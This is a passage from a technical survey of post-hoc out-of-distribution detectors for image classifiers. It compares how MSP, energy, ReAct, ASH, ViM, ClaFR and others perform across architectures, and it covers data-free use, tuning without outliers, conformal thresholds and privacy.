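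An AUROC of 22.68% means that ASH-S usually ranks inputs backwards, giving unfamiliar images higher scores than familiar ones. The scores still contain useful information, since flagging the high ones instead of the low ones would give an AUROC of 77.32%, better than energy alone. But the user would have to know that the ranking is reversed, and couldn't learn this from familiar images alone.

The size of an improvement also depends on the baseline. ReAct gains 21 points over energy on ConvNeXt-B, mainly because energy scores so poorly there. In Kim and colleagues' tests, plain MSP scored 80.3% on that architecture and 80.6% on ViT-B/16, about the same as ReAct.

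Zhao and colleagues also found that results varied between models when they tested eight ImageNet models on eight outlier sets. ASH-S had the best AUROC on ResNet-50, at 90.3%, but averaged only 38.3% over all eight models. VRA scored 88.6% on ResNet-50 and 16.7% on a large vision transformer. Their own method, computed from familiar data, had the highest average, at 83.2%, compared with 81.3% for ReAct and 78.5% for MSP.

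Results can even reverse within one architecture. Two of the eight models were MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolution nor attention. ASH-B scored 21.7% on the smaller Mixer and 83.2% on the larger, where it beat every other method. So a method's good result on one size of a model is weak evidence that it will work well on the next larger size.

Some differences come from a method's settings rather than the network. Zhao and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 82.0% for ReAct and 31.7% for energy with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. The original ASH experiments, also with a DenseNet, reported 26.5% for ReAct and 26.6% for energy. The two energy results are fairly close, so the test images can't explain most of the gap between the ReAct results. The most likely cause is a poorly chosen cap on activations in ReAct.

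The best method can also depend on the measure used. One of the two versions of AdaSCALE had a higher AUROC than RAS in seven of eight pairings of network and training set, but RAS had the lowest FPR95 in six.

### The same architecture trained differently

Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes, including adversarial training, data augmentation, contrastive learning and newer combinations of techniques. The test inputs were near-OOD and far-OOD images, two sets of small greyscale pictures and a collection of simple synthetic images. They retuned the detectors for each model, so settings left over from a standard network can't explain a bad result.

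In these tests, more accurate classifiers were better at detecting OOD inputs only up to the 76.2% accuracy of the original ResNet-50, although researchers often assume that detection improves with accuracy. Below this level, accuracy and AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.38, mostly because adversarially trained models did badly on both. Above it, the correlation averaged only −0.08 across detectors, but the detectors differed. SCALE and ReAct performed much worse on the more accurate models, GEN hardly any worse, and KL Matching no worse. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to strong regularisation, such as Mixup, which makes the features sparser and narrows the range of the largest logits.

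Accuracy has a direct effect on detectors that confuse errors with unfamiliar inputs. AUROC averages over ID inputs, so it splits exactly into two parts, where a is the classifier's accuracy:

AUROC = a · AUROC(correct) + (1 − a) · AUROC(wrong)

The first part compares OOD inputs with the ID inputs that the classifier labels correctly, and the second compares them with the ID inputs it misclassifies. Krumpl and colleagues measured both parts for three detectors. The third detector, GRAM, compares correlations between feature channels in several layers with those seen in training.

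| Detector | Against correctly labelled ID images | Against wrongly labelled ID images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7 | 67.7 |
| KNN | 89.1 | 84.0 |
| GRAM | 89.7 | 89.7 |

If accuracy rises by ten percentage points and both parts stay the same, MSP gains 2.3 points, KNN gains 0.5 and GRAM gains nothing. This helps explain why AUROC rose steeply with accuracy for MSP and GEN in the lower range, but only modestly for KNN.

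In an analysis of variance, Krumpl and colleagues attributed 34% of the differences in AUROC to the type of OOD images and 21% to the particular pairing of model and detector. The pairing mattered far more than the choice of model or detector alone. When they left out the near-OOD sets, on which all detectors struggle, the pairing's share rose to 33%.

ASH, SCALE, ReAct, DICE and GradNorm all had their best or nearly best results on the original ResNet-50. Krumpl and colleagues conclude that these methods are specialised for the kind of network researchers usually develop them on. They recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics for heavily regularised models. Specialisation made SCALE less predictable, but it still had the best average rank over all 56 models, at 5.2, ahead of GRAM at 6.5.

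GRAM's second place is surprising because it ranks 18th in Mondal and colleagues' ImageNet-1K comparison, with an AUROC of 72.5%. Krumpl and colleagues chose a different implementation because it follows the original method and includes the intermediate layers. The test images also differ, so the implementation may not explain the whole gap. But a detector's published ranking evidently depends on its implementation as well as its formula.

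### Near, far and other test sets

The next table shows AUROC for seven detectors on the OpenOOD networks, as Mondal and colleagues report it.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 90.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
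| KNN | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| RMDS | 89.8 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 86.4 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 93.5 | 72.1 | 92.7 |

ASH ranks last on CIFAR-10 but first on ImageNet-1K. On ImageNet-1K, it scores more than ten points higher than MSP on the far sets but only two points higher on the near ones, so an average over all the sets mostly reflects its success on the easier images. KNN scores five points higher than MSP on the far sets and five points lower on the near ones.

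Results differ even between the two near sets that Guglielmo and Masana report, and KNN's loss to MSP comes mainly from one of them. KNN scored only 62.6% on SSB-hard, against 72.1% for MSP, but the two nearly tied on NINCO, at 79.6% and 80.0%. RAS raised the AUROC of energy by 3.5 points on NINCO but lowered it by 0.8 on SSB-hard.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier replaced the two groups with three, sorting outlier sets into near, middle and far by their distance from the training images in CLIP's feature space. House numbers, for example, fall in the middle group for a CIFAR classifier and in the far group for a Tiny ImageNet classifier. They counted detectors as tied for first if they were statistically indistinguishable from the best. For convolutional networks, energy and the maximum logit led on near images, but CTM and fDBD increasingly took the lead in the middle and far groups. For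 fine-tuned vision transformers, detectors that measure how badly the main training directions reconstruct an input's features were among the best in every group. With only two groups, eight detectors tied for first on the far images for a transformer trained on CIFAR-100. After that far group was split, a reconstruction method alone came first in the middle group, and Residual and ViM tied for first in the new far group.

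Results also depend on which images the test counts as familiar. When Guglielmo and Masana counted altered pictures of known classes as familiar in their ImageNet-1K test, energy dropped from 84.0% to 66.7% and GradNorm from 83.3% to 75.2%, so energy went from slightly ahead to more than eight points behind. Mondal and colleagues' tests count such pictures as OOD. There, energy scored 42.4% on images from BigGAN, which generates pictures of a requested ImageNet class, meaning that it tended to rate the generated pictures as more familiar than real photographs. This is a mistake only if the user wants to catch generated pictures of known classes.

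If the best detector depends on the network, measurements of the network might help to choose one. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used eight measures of neural collapse to predict a shortlist of good detectors, without needing any outliers for the new network. They trained the predictor on VGG-13 networks and tested it on ResNet-18. They scored each shortlist by the gap between its best detector and the best of all 22, on a measure of undetected errors. The gap was 0.93 on near images, 0.88 on middle ones and 0.50 on far ones, compared with 2.08, 3.56 and 2.57 for always using CTM, the strongest single choice.

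Much of this advantage comes from the shortlist's length of about eight detectors. A random shortlist of the same size had shortfalls of about 1.4 to 1.5, also well below CTM's. The user still has to pick one of the eight. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned vision transformers, the predictor did about as well as a random shortlist, so for now the approach works only between closely related convolutional networks.

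### Stacking methods

The worst results above come from combining an enhancing method with a score. A component that helps on one network can reverse the ranking on another, so adding components doesn't necessarily make a detector safer.

Guglielmo and Masana combined RAS with three scores on the four main OpenOOD set-ups. The table gives the AUROC before and after adding RAS.

| Training set | Energy | GEN | ViM |
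|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0 → 90.2 | 90.3 → 90.6 | 90.6 → 91.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.2 → 82.1 | 80.2 → 82.5 | 75.3 → 75.3 |
| ImageNet-200 | 87.5 → 89.5 | 88.3 → 89.0 | 82.9 → 83.5 |
| ImageNet-1K | 84.0 → 86.6 | 84.6 → 85.9 | 84.3 → 82.5 |

Guglielmo and Masana write that RAS guarantees a consistent improvement whatever the score, but ViM lost almost two points with it on ImageNet-1K. Replacing the feature values may well distort the residual that ViM relies on. ViM's results are also less certain than the others, because Guglielmo and Masana lacked some of the training data and fitted ViM on evaluation images. On ImageNet-1K, GEN was slightly better than energy without RAS and slightly worse with it, so the best score without an enhancing method isn't always the best one with it.

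Combining two complete scores is more promising if they make different mistakes. Wang and Xiao standardised MSP and the largest cosine with a class centre, then added them with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. On ImageNet-1K validation images, MSP alone had an AUROC of 84.8%, the cosine alone 91.2% and the sum 92.0%. The final tests covered near and far images for four training sets, and CTM's cosine alone did slightly better than the sum in four of these eight cases.

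A weighted sum needs weights, and Novello and colleagues compare four alternatives, using 28 scores. In their convention a high score means unfamiliar.

- A majority vote gives each detector its own threshold and counts how many flag the input, with ties going to OOD.
- The empirical distribution method finds the share of familiar calibration images whose scores are all at or below the new input's, and flags the input if the share is high.
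- Copulas estimate the same joint distribution with a formula that allows for dependence between the scores.
- Centre-outward quantiles use optimal transport to match the familiar images' scores to nested shells, and flag inputs that fall outside a chosen shell.

With two detectors, the vote and the empirical distribution method can reach opposite decisions about the same input. Suppose an input scores as more unfamiliar than every calibration image on one detector but is at the median on the other. A tied vote counts as OOD, so the vote flags the input. The empirical distribution method gives it a value of at most 0.5, because only half the calibration images are at or below it on the second score. If the two scores are independent, accepting 95% of familiar images requires a threshold of about 0.70, so the method accepts the input. The vote suits detectors that each catch a different kind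 of outlier, and the distribution method suits detectors that raise false alarms on different familiar images.

Novello and colleagues found that good combinations of scores outperform the best single detectors, but many scores are redundant, so the user has to choose which ones to combine. They propose one selection method for when real outliers are available and another that uses substitute outliers, similar to outlier exposure. The combined score still produces a single ranking of inputs, so Wang and Xiao's theorem applies to it as to any other score. A combination chosen on one set of outliers can perform worse on another set than the individual scores it contains.

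## What each method needs when the training data is gone

Many people deploy classifiers that someone else trained, and the training set may be confidential, lost or too large to keep. The methods a user can still run depend on how much of the model they can access and which ID images they have. The table covers four situations: the user sees only the output probabilities, has the full model but no data, has also collected some unlabelled ID images, or still has the original labelled training set. "Altered" means that only a modified version of the method can run.

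| Method | Probabilities only | Full model, no data | Model and unlabelled ID images | Model and labelled training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, GEN, LogitGap | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum logit, energy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ODIN | Altered: temperature only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GradNorm, ASH, SCALE, Anti-coherence | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ReAct | No | Altered: cap from the input itself | Yes | Yes |
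| DICE, fDBD, NCI | No | Altered: no training average | Yes | Yes |
| RAS | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| KNN, Residual, ViM, pNML | No | No | Yes, if there are enough images | Yes |
| Mahalanobis, CADRef, CORE, KL Matching | No | No | Altered: predicted labels or none | Yes |

The table covers only the score. Settings and thresholds have data needs of their own.

### Only the output probabilities

*Adapting in the Dark* (2026) examines commercial interfaces, including those of OpenAI, Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision, and concludes that most return the softmax probabilities but hide the logits. MSP and GEN can be computed from the probabilities alone. LogitGap can too, because the difference between two logits equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. The energy and the maximum logit can't be computed without the logits themselves.

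GEN is sensitive to small probabilities, so its score changes if an interface rounds them to zero. Other interfaces return only the predicted label and its confidence, which is enough for MSP but not for GEN.

Familiar images help even when the user can't see inside the model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (2021) fits an isolation forest to the classifier's probabilities. An isolation forest is a set of random decision trees that need few splits to separate an unusual point from the rest. *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (2024), by Lee, Byun and colleagues, alters a new input and a similar familiar one in the same way, then compares how the model's outputs change. This can detect an unfamiliar input that the model labels confidently, but it requires extra queries for every input. A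 user with labelled familiar images can also run KL Matching, which compares only probabilities.

### The full model without data

Access to the full model adds the features and the last-layer weights, W. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, designed a detector called ClaFR for cases where privacy puts the training data out of reach. ViM finds the main directions of the features from training images, whereas ClaFR takes its directions from W:

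1. Apply singular value decomposition to W. This gives perpendicular directions in feature space, ordered by how strongly the last layer responds to them.
2. Keep the strongest directions, U, until their singular values make up about 90% of the total.
3. Scale the input's features to length one, and measure how much of that length lies in the directions kept.

S(x) = ‖ẑU‖₂

In the small classifier, the 90% rule keeps all three directions that W spans. The familiar input (2, 2, 1, 1) lies entirely within them and scores 1, while the unfamiliar input (5, 0, 0, 0) scores 0.87. ClaFR ranks the two inputs correctly, unlike all seven output scores, because it responds to the one direction in which the features can change without affecting any logit. Without the scaling in step 3, the scores would be 3.16 and 4.33, which would reverse the order.

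On an ImageNet ResNet-50, ClaFR had an average AUROC of about 89% over five outlier sets, compared with 86% for ASH, 84% for ViM and 62% for Mahalanobis. ClaFR therefore did better in this test without training data than ViM and Mahalanobis did with it. Its lead over ASH is less certain, because ClaFR's FPR95 averages 34% on iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, while Djurisic and colleagues reported 23% for ASH-S on the same four sets with a ResNet-50. The MSP results in the two papers also differ, so the networks were probably not trained alike.

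ClaFR may suit some transformers less well. ViT-B/16 has 768 features and a thousand ImageNet classes, so the rows of W can span the whole feature space. In that case, only the 90% rule excludes any part of the space. Wang and colleagues ran their ImageNet tests on only two networks, both convolutional.

Without the training data, methods that normally use a training average lose more detection performance than other methods. DICE, for example, does worse when it prunes weights by size alone. BATS is an exception because the batch normalisation layers already store the statistics it needs.

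### Some unlabelled images

Ranked Activation Shift (RAS) needs an average profile of sorted features, and Guglielmo and Masana tested how many images it takes to compute one. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a few images were enough for RAS to beat the plain energy score. Unlabelled images held out from training gave almost the same results as training images, so the user does not need the original data.

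A profile needs few images because each image supplies a complete sorted list of features, and the average of those lists has only 2,048 values. A covariance matrix for the same features has about 2.1 million distinct entries and is not invertible when estimated from fewer than 2,049 images. Users with less data have to add a small constant to its diagonal or keep fewer directions. Even researchers with the full ImageNet training set often use only part of it. *WDiscOOD* (2023) used 200,000 random images for both KNN and Mahalanobis.

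ViM may also work without training images. On ImageNet-1K, the version that Guglielmo and Masana fitted on evaluation images had an AUROC of 84.3%, and the standard version averages 84.5% over the same five sets in the OpenOOD results. On CIFAR-10, the version fitted on evaluation images had 90.6% and the standard version 91.9%. These results are encouraging, but the comparison is not a clean test because fitting a detector on evaluation images could make those images look more familiar to it than new ones would.

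Missing labels matter most for methods that use class means. The classifier's predictions can replace the labels, although a network with 80% accuracy would put about a fifth of the images in the wrong class. A method can also ignore classes and fit one Gaussian to all the features. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley and Culbertson, 2026) tested this approach on 59 pairings of a pretrained model and a task, in vision and language. Detection depended strongly on the model, and the choice of detector mattered less as models grew. The models were frozen and general-purpose, so these results may not carry over to a classifier trained from scratch on one dataset.

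A user who can label a few images can compute class averages directly. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) computes them at several layers from a small labelled calibration set. With any method, images collected while the system is running may include unfamiliar ones, and if the user treats them all as familiar, the detector will accept more images like the unfamiliar ones.

### How much the data improves detection

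Liu and colleagues tested GEN, which uses only probabilities, and ViM, which uses training features, on the same six ImageNet classifiers. The figures are averages over four outlier sets.

| Network | GEN, AUROC | ViM, AUROC | GEN, FPR95 | ViM, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 80.00 | 90.53 | 81.00 | 42.50 |
| RepVGG | 81.33 | 87.65 | 66.00 | 50.95 |
| ResNet-50-D | 82.75 | 89.03 | 62.08 | 53.28 |
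| DeiT | 84.61 | 85.28 | 59.68 | 69.81 |
| Swin | 91.46 | 94.09 | 32.28 | 31.01 |
| ViT | 94.31 | 96.16 | 26.14 | 18.46 |

ViM leads by six to ten points of AUROC on the three convolutional networks and by less than three on the transformers. On DeiT, GEN's FPR95 is better by ten points. The size of ViM's lead depends as much on the outliers as on the network. On BiT, ViM leads by 17 points on Textures but by less than one on iNaturalist photographs, so a user who expects outliers like those photographs would gain almost nothing from the training data.

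This comparison overstates the value of the data, because ViM also uses the features and GEN does not. Keeping GEN as the output score and adding one component at a time is a fairer test. Liu and colleagues' results for the six networks give these averages:

| Score | Needs from familiar data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GEN | Nothing | 85.7 |
| GEN with ReAct\* | Nothing | 86.0 |
| GEN with ReAct | One cap | 87.2 |
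| GEN with the residual | The principal subspace | 90.5 |

ReAct\* adds only 0.3 points of AUROC on average. Nearly all of that comes from RepVGG, where AUROC rises from 81.3% to 82.9%; on the other five networks the change is at most about 0.2 points. By comparison, a cap set from familiar images adds 1.5 points, and the principal subspace adds almost five. ReAct\* therefore gains little from the features alone, but features can still be useful without training data, since ClaFR gains much more from them by comparing them with W.

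How much training data helps also depends on the architecture. It helped transformers more than convolutional networks in Kim and colleagues' comparison of Anti-coherence with CADRef, but helped them less than convolutional networks in Liu and colleagues' tests. The two comparisons use different methods and outliers, so neither gives a general estimate of how much performance is lost without training data.

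### Storage, time and accuracy

The storage figures below are for 2,048 features and a thousand classes, at four bytes per number. The running times are relative to the energy score and come from Guglielmo and Masana, who measured them on a smaller network, a ResNet-18.

| Method | What it stores | Size | Needs labels? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Nothing | 0 | No | 1.00 |
| ASH, SCALE | Nothing | 0 | No | 1.02–1.05 |
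| ODIN | Nothing | 0 | No | 4.86 |
| ReAct | One cap | 4 bytes | No | 1.01 |
| RAS | One profile | 8 KB | No | 1.06 |
| DICE | One bit per last-layer weight | 256 KB | No | 1.51 |
| KL Matching | 1,000 × 1,000 probabilities | 4 MB | Yes | – |
| ViM | 1,000 directions × 2,048 features | 8 MB | No | – |
| Mahalanobis | Class means and a covariance matrix | 25 MB | Yes | – |
| KNN, 200,000 images | One feature vector per image | 1.6 GB | No | – |
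| KNN, all of ImageNet-1K | One feature vector per image | 10.5 GB | No | – |

BiT has 44.5 million parameters, which take up about 178 MB. The Mahalanobis statistics add 14% to the model's size, while a full KNN bank is nearly sixty times as large as the model. KNN is also slow if it compares an input with every stored vector, which takes 2.6 billion multiplications, more than half of what a ResNet-50 needs to process the image. The Mahalanobis distance needs only about six million if the user transforms the class means in advance.

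ODIN is the only method in the table that needs gradients, and its measured slowdown is well above the factor of three expected from counting passes through the network. DICE's extra time is probably avoidable. The method removes the same weights for every input, so a user can store the pruned matrix once and run it like an ordinary last layer.

Output and reference scores never change the predicted label. ReAct, ASH and DICE can change it, but the user can avoid this by running the last layer a second time on the original features and weights, which takes about two million multiplications. There is little need for this with RAS, which changed accuracy by at most 0.21 percentage points in Guglielmo and Masana's tests.

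### Choosing settings without outliers

Even detectors that need no training data, such as ASH, usually have settings that researchers tune on outliers. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found that results vary so much with the tuning outliers that the ranking of detectors can change. They propose using some of the training classes as outliers instead:

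1. Choose M classes at random and train a new copy of the network on the others. Repeat this with several random choices.
2. Search for the detector settings that best separate the held-out classes from the rest, judged by average AUROC over all the copies.
3. Do the same for several values of M, check each result on fresh samples, and keep the best.
4. Use those settings with the original network.

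They compared this with two substitutes for outliers that are easier to produce, Gaussian noise images and familiar images with a small adversarial change. The table gives average AUROC over the five OpenOOD sets for an ImageNet-1K ResNet-50. The last column shows results with the benchmark's usual tuning on real outliers.

| Detector | Number of settings | Noise | Adversarial images | Held-out classes | Real outliers |
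|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 87.2 | 85.0 | 86.6 | 87.2 |
| ASH | 1 | 87.6 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 88.7 |
| VRA | 3 | 82.3 | 83.2 | 85.2 | 88.0 |
| PLF | 7 | 84.5 | 84.2 | 86.4 | 87.9 |

For ReAct and ASH, which have one setting each, at least one easily obtained substitute works about as well as real outliers, but it is a different substitute for each detector. VRA and PLF have more settings, so they can overfit the tuning images more easily. For these two detectors, held-out classes beat both substitutes but remain 1.5 to 2.8 points behind real outliers. That gap may be partly artificial, since the real tuning outliers share a source with one of the test sets. In Mondal and colleagues' results for PLF with this network, their method has a higher AUROC than noise on three of the five sets and a lower one on the other two, although they write that their method is best on all five.

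Held-out classes come from the same collection as the other training images, so they mostly resemble near-OOD inputs. PLF's results fit this. Tuning it on held-out classes instead of real outliers raised its near-OOD AUROC from 76.8% to 78.1% and lowered its far-OOD AUROC from 95.3% to 91.9%. VRA, however, got worse on both.

Settings chosen with real outliers can also work poorly if there are too few kinds of outliers, even when they come from the right source. *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* tested the same procedure on a classifier that identifies radio transmitters. When PLF's settings were chosen using an unknown transmitter's signals from one day, its AUROC on that transmitter's signals from another day was 45.0%, worse than guessing. Settings chosen using held-out classes gave 93.2%. With the two days swapped, the results were almost equal, at 75.7%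 and 75.8%.

The procedure requires the labelled training set and a lot of computing. For ImageNet-1K, Mondal and colleagues tried six values of M with five random choices each, which meant training thirty additional networks. Someone who has only the finished model cannot do this, but the developer can run the procedure before the data becomes unavailable and publish the settings, one number for ASH and seven for PLF. If the settings are not published, such users have to rely on noise images or fixed values, as *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) did for ODIN and Mahalanobis when no outliers were available.

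### Setting a threshold

Every detector needs in-distribution (ID) inputs to set a useful threshold. Kim and colleagues' score needs no training data, but they still set its threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID images. AUROC does not reflect this need because it doesn't use a fixed threshold.

A threshold chosen for one network can't simply be reused on another. In Guglielmo and Masana's tests, familiar images had an average energy score of 9.1 on a CIFAR-10 network and 17.2 on an ImageNet network. Unfamiliar images averaged 12.3 on the ImageNet network, so a threshold that suited the CIFAR-10 network would accept most of them as familiar.

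Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, apply a method that turns the scores of n familiar calibration images into a threshold with a guarantee. If s_1, …, s_n are those scores, a new input with score s gets the p-value

p = (1 + number of s_i ≤ s) / (1 + n)

The detector rejects the input if p is at most α, the share of familiar inputs the user is willing to reject. With 99 calibration images and α = 5%, it rejects any input that scores below the fifth-lowest calibration score. With fewer than 19 calibration images, p is always above 5%, so the detector rejects nothing. The guarantee assumes that the calibration images come from the same distribution as the familiar inputs the detector will meet.

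It also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. For one particular set, the share of familiar inputs that the detector rejects is a random draw from a Beta distribution:

Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋

With 99 calibration images and a target of 5%, 90% of calibration sets give an actual false-alarm rate between about 2% and 9%. With 999 images, the range narrows to between about 3.9% and 6.2%. Novello and colleagues checked the formula on house-number images by drawing 53 calibration sets of 10,000, and the spread of the results closely matched the formula. They also describe a stricter correction that, with a chosen probability, keeps the false-alarm rate at or below its target for the particular calibration set in use. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) gives a similar guarantee and calculates how many calibration images it requires.

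A detector that needs no data to compute its score may still need several hundred familiar images before anyone can rely on its false-alarm rate. These images don't need labels and don't have to come from the training set. They can be used to set the false-alarm rate, but not to estimate how many unfamiliar inputs the detector will miss.

*Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) suggests choosing the detection threshold using familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. In its tests, the threshold that best separated right from wrong predictions was always higher than the best one for real outliers, so it erred towards rejecting too many inputs. Finding the misclassified images requires labels, though, and the paper tested a confidence output learned during training, not a post-hoc score.

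A good AUROC doesn't guarantee good performance at the chosen threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors for reinforcement learning, found that on harder anomalies some detectors rank normal and abnormal moments well, but their scores cross the calibrated threshold too late. It recommends deciding first whether ranking, false alarms or delay matters most.

### Published statistics, substitute images and privacy

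A developer who has to delete the training data can first compute most of what the detectors need. The ReAct cap, the RAS profile, the overall mean, the class means and the covariance matrix together take about 25 MB for the network in the storage table. The developer can also publish a threshold for each detector, such as the score that 95% of held-out familiar images exceed, which adds only one number per detector. These statistics and thresholds apply to a single version of the model, so anyone who fine-tunes it needs new ones, but a ClaFR user can simply recompute the method's directions from the new W.

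Statistics differ in how much they could reveal about individual training images. A cap or a profile averaged over a million images contains very little information about any one of them. A class mean reveals more if the class is small, and if the class has only one image, the mean is that image's feature vector. Each limit of a bounding box is an extreme value from a particular training image. A KNN bank contains a feature vector for every image, so publishing it could defeat the purpose of withholding the data.

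If no statistics exist, substitute images might help. *Distilling the Unknown to Unveil Certainty* (2023) changes random noise step by step until the classifier treats it as familiar, using general assumptions about natural images when the training data is unavailable. These images may be more typical than real ones, so a threshold set on them could reject too many real familiar inputs. *SIO* (2023) trains an image generator on the real data, which has to happen before the data is gone unless a suitable generator already exists. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) needs only a small familiar sample, not the original training set, but it trains a detector on synthetic outliers and so does not avoid outlier training.

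Being able to synthesise familiar-looking images from a classifier also weakens the privacy argument for data-free detectors. Such a detector lets a user work without seeing the training images, which may be all that a contract requires, but the classifier's weights still contain information from those images. A rule against keeping anything derived from personal data could therefore apply to both the published statistics and the classifier.
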